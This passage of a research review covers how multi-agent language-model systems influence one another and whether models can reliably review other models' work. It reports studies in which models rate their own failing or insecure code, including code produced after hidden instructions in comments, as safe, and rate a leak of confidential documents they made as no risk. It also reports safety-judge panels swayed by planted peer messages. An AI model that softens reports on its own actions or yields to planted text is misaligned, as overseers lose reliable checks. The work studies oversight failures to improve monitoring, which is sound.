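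The measure's main weakness for agents is that it concerns wording. A reply that quotes a peer's argument in order to reject it may be easy to predict from the peer's text, even though the agent has kept its answer. The probabilities also come from a separate model, Llama 3.2-3B in the main analysis, so they show what that model could predict, not what the writer used. A hidden document that shapes both speakers' words distorts this measure, as it does ordinary transfer entropy.

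Researchers who can run the agent's own model can directly measure its preference between two answers, as Batra and colleagues did. They also compared blocking attention to peers' messages with replacing those messages with filler text. In Qwen3.5-9B, blocking removed only 80% of the peers' effect, because 24 of the model's 32 layers carry earlier text forward in a running state that blocking attention doesn't affect. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 132%, meaning that the agent favored the peer's answer less than it did after reading filler. Blocking attention is therefore not equivalent to removing a message, and the difference depends on the model's design.

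### From exposure to influence

Liu and colleagues start from a model of how agents combine what they read, instead of looking for patterns in a log. The model first gives each peer a score, which is the agent's exposure to that peer multiplied by the peer's *social power*. Peers have high social power if many agents read them, especially agents that are widely read themselves. The influence of peer j on agent i is then

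C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / (sum of s_ik^(1/β) over all peers k),

where s is the score and β is the *attention width*. Suppose an agent reads three peers with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Peer's score | Influence at β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 50% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 20% | 30% |

The agent reads all three peers in every case, but when its attention is narrow, almost all of the influence comes from one. To measure the effect on a group, Liu and colleagues calculate how much weight each agent's starting estimate has in the group's final estimate. The *effective sample size* is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten agents with equal weights count as ten, but if one agent has 91% of the weight and the other nine have 1% each, the group counts as only 1.2 agents. If nearly all agents focus on the same peer, the effective sample size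 can't exceed eight, however large the group is.

In groups of 24 agents solving hidden-profile tasks, Liu and colleagues gave a confidently wrong agent a central position. Accuracy was 64 percentage points higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. The harness used the formula to decide which peers' messages each agent would see, so narrow attention meant that agents saw fewer peers. The experiment shows that restricting agents' view to a dominant peer can mislead a group, but it did not measure how a language model divides its attention among the messages it reads or how much each one influences it.

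A separate test comes closer to that question. Each agent started with a numerical estimate and revised it after reading others. The model predicts a new estimate of

(1 − λ) × own starting estimate + λ × influence-weighted average of the estimates it read.

Agents told to keep their starting view had a median λ of 0.25, which leaves a weight of 0.75 for their own estimate. The formula explained 74% of the variation in the groups' final estimates.

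Batra and colleagues calculated a similar number from how often agents were right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between agents' correctness, three agents count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. On questions the agents initially disagreed on, three copies of a model counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, and as 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. The copies had therefore lost about one independent vote without any communication, and debate removed most of another.

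### Choosing the message at random

A researcher who controls what an agent reads can rule out hidden causes by assigning messages at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent sees a peer message that argues for A or one that argues for B. No document or shared prior can have affected the toss, so any mutual information between the message and the agent's answer must come from the agent having read the message. The mutual information is 1 bit if the agent always follows the message, 0.28 bits if it follows in 80% of runs, and zero if it ignores the message. Mutual information is the simplest of these measures, but it is reliable evidence of influence when the messages are random. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use it in this way to check whether one agent responds to another at all.

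In a controlled group, researchers can delete a message, replace it, change its label, or ask the agent to try again alone. They can't do this with a public log, so the Moltbook studies had to rely on baselines such as shuffled votes.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, combined several of these tests. An agent received evidence, such as passages or a description of a database, along with either another agent's draft answer or a neutral placeholder. Across five models and five benchmarks, the draft led agents to give a wrong answer to 297 (11%) of the 2,667 questions they could solve from the evidence alone. Answering a second time doesn't by itself explain these errors. On a database task, GPT-4o mini abandoned 17 right answers when its second attempt included the draft and two when it didn't. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined,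 the agent switched to the same wrong answer as the draft.

They then reversed the draft's conclusion but kept its format and citations. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, turning a right conclusion into a wrong one lowered accuracy, and the opposite change raised it. When they altered only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was significant in four of nine combinations, so the supporting text evidently affected accuracy too.

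Changing the source's label from a teammate to an "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference. The Identity Bias Coefficient and Batra and colleagues' swap of own and peer responses both show that other labels matter more. In another of their tests, describing a peer as having a strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds that a model gave the peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied them by 1.0 to 2.2. A test of authorship therefore has to keep any hints about reliability the same.

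### What counts as an empty message?

Replacing a message with unrelated text of the same length controls for the extra reading, but the replacement may not be neutral. Bertalanič and Fortuna used peers' reasoning about other problems, which they note may have taught agents useful arithmetic steps. Unrelated text can also do harm. In Batra and colleagues' test of how early agents settle on an answer, adding meaningless filler before the forced answer made little difference, but adding reasoning about another question cut the gap between debate and reconsidering alone from 43 to 4.6 percentage points. A careful study would use both meaningless filler and unrelated reasoning as replacements.

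*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents (2026)* used further controls with agents that exchange lists of numbers instead of text. The researchers swapped messages between questions, set every number to zero, or replaced the numbers with random ones that had the same average and spread as the originals. They also sent an agent its own message through the channel that normally carried its peer's. This last control is also useful for text because it removes the peer's contribution without changing how the message is delivered.

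Even an empty message changes some answers, and a few of those changes will be improvements. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make communication look more useful than it is. Researchers sometimes estimate the value of messages with an imagined *oracle* that picks the right answer whenever the agent found it either with or without the messages. If an agent misses 40 of 100 four-option questions and a second agent guesses at random, an oracle choosing between their answers gains about ten right answers from the guesses.

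Li and colleagues gave agents either messages written for other questions or the same question with its options reordered. When matched to real messages by how many answers they changed, these uninformative inputs produced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain. Real text messages still led to significantly more right answers than the matched inputs in five of seven tests, so they contained some useful information.

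Counting corrections and losses separately is more informative. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved each agent's first answer and reasoning, then reused them with different messages. The table covers pairs of Qwen3-4B agents in which exactly one had answered a medical question correctly.

| Message from the peer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Average of the two |
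|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| Answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |

An agent that never changed its answer would average 50%, and so would one that always copied its peer. Agents shown a peer's full reasoning corrected twice as many mistakes as those shown only its answer, but they also abandoned almost three times as many right answers. The agents were only slightly better at telling good messages from bad ones.

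The test without a peer message should also use the same instructions as the test with one. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its earlier answer and asked again, with no peer text. It changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt just asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider. If only the prompt with peer text tells the agent to reconsider, the effect of that instruction will be mistaken for peer influence.

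### Why deletion is biased

Deleting a message also changes the situation of every agent that would have read it. Suppose a planner writes a plan and a second agent carries it out. The team succeeds 70% of the time with the planner's usual plans but only 40% when the plan is deleted, because the second agent isn't used to working without one. A particular plan that leads to success 60% of the time would seem to add 20 percentage points compared with deletion, even though it does 10 points worse than the planner's usual plans.

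Chen and colleagues prove that more runs don't remove this bias, although more runs do make the estimate of the 40% more precise. The bias is the same for all the messages the planner could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It does affect comparisons between agents, because losing one agent's message may disrupt the team more than losing another's.

Their alternative is to draw other messages from the same agent in the same situation, put each in place of the original, and run the rest of the task again. The credit for a message is

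average result with this message − average result over the messages the agent might have written.

The weaker plan then gets 60 − 70, or −10 points. In a team of two agents, four runs per message were enough to rank messages nearly as consistently as far more runs. A model trained to predict the credit from the same runs did much worse.

Resampling is exact only if the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and memory, or if the researcher can redraw any random parts. It measures the value of one message relative to the peer's usual ones, while deletion measures the value of having a message at all, including the disruption its absence causes. If all of the planner's plans are equally helpful, resampling gives each one a credit of zero, although the team would do much worse without a planner.

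### A design that separates peer, self and prior

A single experiment can combine these methods. The researcher first has every agent answer alone and saves the answers with their reasoning. Fresh copies of the model then answer the same question many times, with the same instruction to think carefully, while the rest of the prompt varies. In the example about the trailing zeros of 100!, suppose an agent first answered 20 and a peer gave the right answer, 24, with reasons. The percentages in the table are invented.

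| What the agent reads besides the question | Answers 24 | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | The prior |
| Its own earlier answer | 15% | Own text: −25 points compared with nothing |
| Its own answer and an unrelated message | 20% | Extra text: +5 points compared with its own answer alone |
| Its own answer and the peer's full message | 70% | Peer's content: +50 points compared with the unrelated message |
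| Its own answer and only the peer's answer | 45% | Peer's reasons: the full message adds 25 points |
| Its own answer and the peer's full message, with the labels swapped | 85% | Authorship: +15 points compared with the true labels |
| An unrelated message, without its own answer | 45% | Baseline for the next row |
| The peer's full message, without its own answer | 80% | Peer's content without own text: +35 points |

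Estimating the prior requires new runs because the saved answers aren't a fair sample of it. An agent chosen because it answered 20 may have given that answer by bad luck, and would often answer 24 if asked again.

In this example, the peer's content adds 50 points when the agent sees its own earlier answer and 35 when it doesn't. The extra 15 points come from undoing harm that its earlier answer had caused. A study that always includes the earlier answer would credit all 50 points to the peer, although deleting that answer would have produced part of the same gain.

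Two more comparisons show what kind of influence the peer had. The first replaces the peer's message with an equally fluent but faulty argument for 22. If the agent now answers 22 about as often as it had answered 24, it follows arguments whether or not they are good. The second replaces the peer's message with a new attempt by the agent's own model. When the peer is a copy of that model answering alone, it can offer only what another attempt would have offered. When the peer is a different model or has private information, any difference between the effects of the two messages is what that peer contributed.

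To follow the effects over several rounds, the researcher can insert the alternative messages into a saved log, restore every agent's memory to its state at that point, and rerun the rest of the debate. Deciding whether communication is worth paying for also requires comparing systems with and without it at the same total cost.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Hao and colleagues, Batra and colleagues, and the study of saved medical answers kept the agent's own earlier answer in the prompt whenever they tested a peer's message, so they can't separate the peer's effect from the effect of removing harm caused by that earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues hid the earlier answer in half of their conditions, but their advisers were invented and gave no reasons.

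## Can models reliably check the work of models like themselves?

Agents can produce more code, actions and research than people have time to check, so developers have other models do part of the checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call this *AI oversight* in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A model may approve a change to a program, rate the risk of an action, grade an answer or review a research result. People hope this will work partly because checking work is often easier than producing it.

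A review is useful only if it adds information that the author lacked or did not use. Suppose 20 of 100 code changes contain a bug, and the author considers all 100 correct. If a reviewer rejects 12 of the faulty changes and 4 of the good ones, 8 of the 84 approved changes have a bug, or 9.5%. A reviewer that misses the same bugs as the author would approve all 100, leaving the share at 20% despite the second approval.

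A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may miss a mistake because of something in its context, or because it would make the same mistake in any context. Reviewing in a new conversation can help only with mistakes that come from the context.

### Rating an action the model has just taken

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as reviewers of code and of actions taken with tools. They kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, it was in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In other versions, it was the model's own previous reply, or the model wrote and rated the action in a single reply.

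In one test, models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated them, and researchers ran each project's tests to see which fixes worked. The models rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the fix was in the previous reply and 89% when they rated it in the same reply. Guessing would give 50%. When the models rated fixes in the conversation where they wrote them, their ratings rose mainly for fixes that failed.

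The bias also affected judgements of safety. The researchers hid instructions in code comments to make the model do something insecure, such as run commands unsafely, and kept the cases in which it obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the resulting code when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Across the computer-use tests, reversals in the opposite direction, from low risk to high, were five to ten times rarer.

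Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect. In a new conversation, attributing the code to the reviewer, to another model or to nobody usually changed average ratings by no more than half a point out of 10. This fits Tsui's finding that models overlook errors in their own turn. The models could evidently recognise most of the bad code, because they did so in a new conversation.

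Developers can easily miss this problem because they often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's fixes in the reviewer's own turn, the reviewer still ranked working fixes above failing ones 99% of the time. A developer who relied on that result would expect a nearly perfect reviewer and might set the approval threshold too low. In some settings, including 200 computer-use scenarios, the bias also appeared when a model rated actions it had not written, but it was generally strongest for the model's own output. A fair test therefore has the reviewer rate its own work in the format it will use in practice. These experiments used short tasks and simple prompts, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown.

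### Does a new session find more errors?

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action and its history into a new conversation for review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a stricter separation, in which the reviewer sees only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that it had written, each with five planted errors.

| Where the review took place | Reported problems that were real | Planted errors found | Combined score (F1) |
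|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, finished work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review in the original session. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over a single review, but Song later excluded one run of the single reviews because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. The remaining comparisons are also imperfect because the new sessions reviewed the Korean material in English, while the original sessions reviewed it in Korean.

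This result conflicts less with self-attribution bias than it seems to. The errors were planted, so the model was not judging its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias weaker in such cases. The tasks also differ, since rating one proposed fix is easier than finding five unknown errors in a document. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so the context was not the main obstacle here.

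### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

A reviewer from another developer may still share the author's mistakes. Counting how often two models agree is a poor test of this, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore created a measure called *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

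To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to those probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, it is

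a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1).

For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they agree on 76% of questions, their CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. For two models that are right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.813. If they agree on 85% of questions, their CAPA is about 0.2, even though they agree more often than the first pair.

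Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good judges resemble good models, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they adjusted for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

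A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself, so, as with self-preference, this need not be favouritism. Choosing a judge that did not write the answer doesn't solve the problem if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

Among 130 open models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though each was compared only with models from other developers. If this trend continues, models will share more of their remaining mistakes just as those mistakes become harder for people to find. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, the questions were multiple-choice, and the study did not establish why the mistakes became more similar.

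*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites other research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though the comparison is only rough.

### How much do five reviewers add?

If one reviewer may share the author's mistake, a developer can ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose five reviewers each give a yes-or-no verdict and are wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

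10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or 5.8%.

Suppose the five reviewers share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, and each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time either way. The majority is then wrong in 20% of the shared cases and 5.8% of the independent ones, or 12.9% of all cases (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%).

| How the five reviewers judge | Majority wrong | Wrong when all five agree |
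|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| One shared judgement in half of cases | 12.9% | 15% |
| Always one shared judgement | 20% | 20% |

Sharing judgements affects unanimous verdicts most. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right when reviewers judge independently, but about one in seven is wrong when they share a judgement in half of cases. A person who checks only the cases where reviewers disagree will then miss most of the panel's mistakes.

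Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula that Batra and colleagues used for debating agents, the nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent voters. At this level of correlation, adding more judges could not raise the count above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

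When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need some correct answers to identify that member. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy.

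Some of these questions are ambiguous, which could make the judges appear to share mistakes. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. They were equivalent to 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole panel is wrong together. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. A vote can't produce the right answer when every reviewer is wrong, so how often this happens limits the panel's accuracy.

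Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few of them could have faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

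Multiple-choice tests may hide failures that models share, because when many models are tested, one will often guess the right option. When Chen asked difficult science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them, though language models graded the answers and may have made mistakes. Code, plans and research usually have no answer options either, so open-ended tests are a better guide to how well models can oversee each other's work.

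### A panel that reads the same message

Reading the same text can also cause reviewers to err together. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models label content as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message from six simulated peers, who either gave the wrong label or said they abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of its six members called it unsafe.

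All six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after the simulated peers did. The table shows how often the models and the panel flagged harmless items across six datasets.

| What the reviewers read | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
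| The item and six abstaining peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| The item and six peers calling it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first row gives a real case to compare with the five-reviewer calculation. Voting reduced false alarms, but much less than it would have if the reviewers' errors had been independent.

Correlation doesn't explain the 100% in the last row, since the predicted rate for independent errors is also 100%. The misleading message made most of the individual reviewers wrong most of the time, and in that case a majority vote raises the error rate. If the five reviewers in the earlier calculation were each wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%, their majority would be wrong 94.2% of the time even with independent errors.

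The panel's failures were mainly false alarms. When a message contradicted a reviewer's verdict, the reviewer switched to "unsafe" about 75% of the time and to "safe" about 17% of the time. The panel missed only slightly more harmful items after the misleading message, 7.7% instead of 6.3%, but a panel that flags every harmless item doesn't help anyone find the harmful ones. A message from one supposed senior reviewer could also change verdicts to "safe". It led Qwen2.5-7B to accept 99.4% of the harmful items it had correctly flagged, while two other models accepted none of the ones they had flagged.

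Hu and Qu also tested four OpenAI models on a smaller set. Depending on the dataset, the wrong message changed 78 to 95% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on harmless items, 8 to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 12 to 58% of GPT-5.4 mini's, so the newest model was not the most resistant. The experiment did not separate social pressure from the effect of reading an answer six times. In their other study, Hu and Qu found that repetition is enough to change many answers even without a speaker. Either way, reviewers who receive the same discussion history or summary before voting are exposed to any error it contains.

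### Private votes and shared suspicions

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) used real assessments to test the effect of sharing them. When a group of agents fails at a task, POIROT asks the agents which component caused the failure. Each agent writes a private assessment of its own work and its peers' work, then votes. In the full version, the agents also read one another's assessments and question each other before voting.

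The experiments used three models in three settings: a collection of failed group tasks, a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a simulated trading firm. On average, having each agent write a private assessment raised the accuracy of the group's verdict by 8.6 percentage points compared with voting straight from the record. Reading the other agents' assessments lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, and questioning each other then raised it by only 0.4 points.

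Almost all of the loss from sharing came from the trading firm, where two of the models lost 49 points each. In the other two settings, sharing changed accuracy by less than one point on average. A data feed at the trading firm reported financial results from after the simulation's date, a harmless oddity that most agents noticed. Agents voting privately usually named the component they considered most serious, which was often the real culprit. After reading that many peers suspected the analyst who used the odd feed, they tended to keep the culprit in their vote and add the analyst, so the analyst could receive as many votes as the culprit. Sharing is therefore most harmful when something conspicuous but irrelevant draws the agents' attention.

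The version with private assessments and no sharing beat a single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and setting. The agents had different roles and records, so they could contribute different information even though they ran on the same model. In the trading firm, only one of the twelve agents was at fault, so most votes came from agents judging another agent's mistake, which probably limited the effect of self-attribution bias.

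The group system had extra information that may explain some of its advantage. It used the true number of faulty components to decide how many top-scoring ones to name, whereas the single evaluator returned its own list and sometimes reported no fault at all.

### What the remedies cost

Each of the common remedies addresses a different source of error.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What remains | Extra cost |
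|---|---|---|---|
| New context | Leniency towards work in the reviewer's own turns | Mistakes the model makes in any context | One more reading, about 5,000 tokens in Song's test |
| Hidden authorship | Bias from a label such as "yours" | Preference for familiar answers, and shared mistakes | Almost none |
| Different model family | Some shared mistakes | Mistakes common to most models | A second model, which may be less accurate |
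| Votes before discussion | Copying between reviewers | Mistakes they all make alone | Several reviews, 5 to 23 times the tokens of one evaluator where POIROT recorded the full cost |
| Outside evidence | Mistakes that all the models share | Anything the evidence doesn't cover | Running tests, finding sources or people's time |

Reviewing work in a new conversation takes a little more compute than asking a follow-up question in the same one, because the system has to process the text again, whereas a follow-up can reuse stored computation. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the review in the original conversation, where the bias is strongest.

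Hiding authorship is easy, but the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues suggest that it removes little of a judge's bias. It also doesn't help if the work still appears in the reviewer's own turn.

Switching to another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

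p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

One study tested 15 open models, taking verdicts from their written answers and from *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

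The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 8% also reduces it to 3.3%. A developer who replaces an accurate reviewer with a less accurate one from another family could therefore end up with more shared mistakes. Kohli's results are consistent with this, since each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different developers.

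Of these remedies, only outside evidence can expose a mistake that every model makes. In the memory experiments by Asadolahi and colleagues, checking answers against retrieved evidence worked far better than asking more models. Tests can check code, and a program can check each step of a mathematical proof. A plan or a research conclusion often has no such check, so a person may have to repeat part of the work or look for new data.

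When nobody knows the right answers, contradictions can still reveal some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share a mistake. After adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a reviewer to be consistent may therefore make its mistakes harder to detect without making it more accurate.
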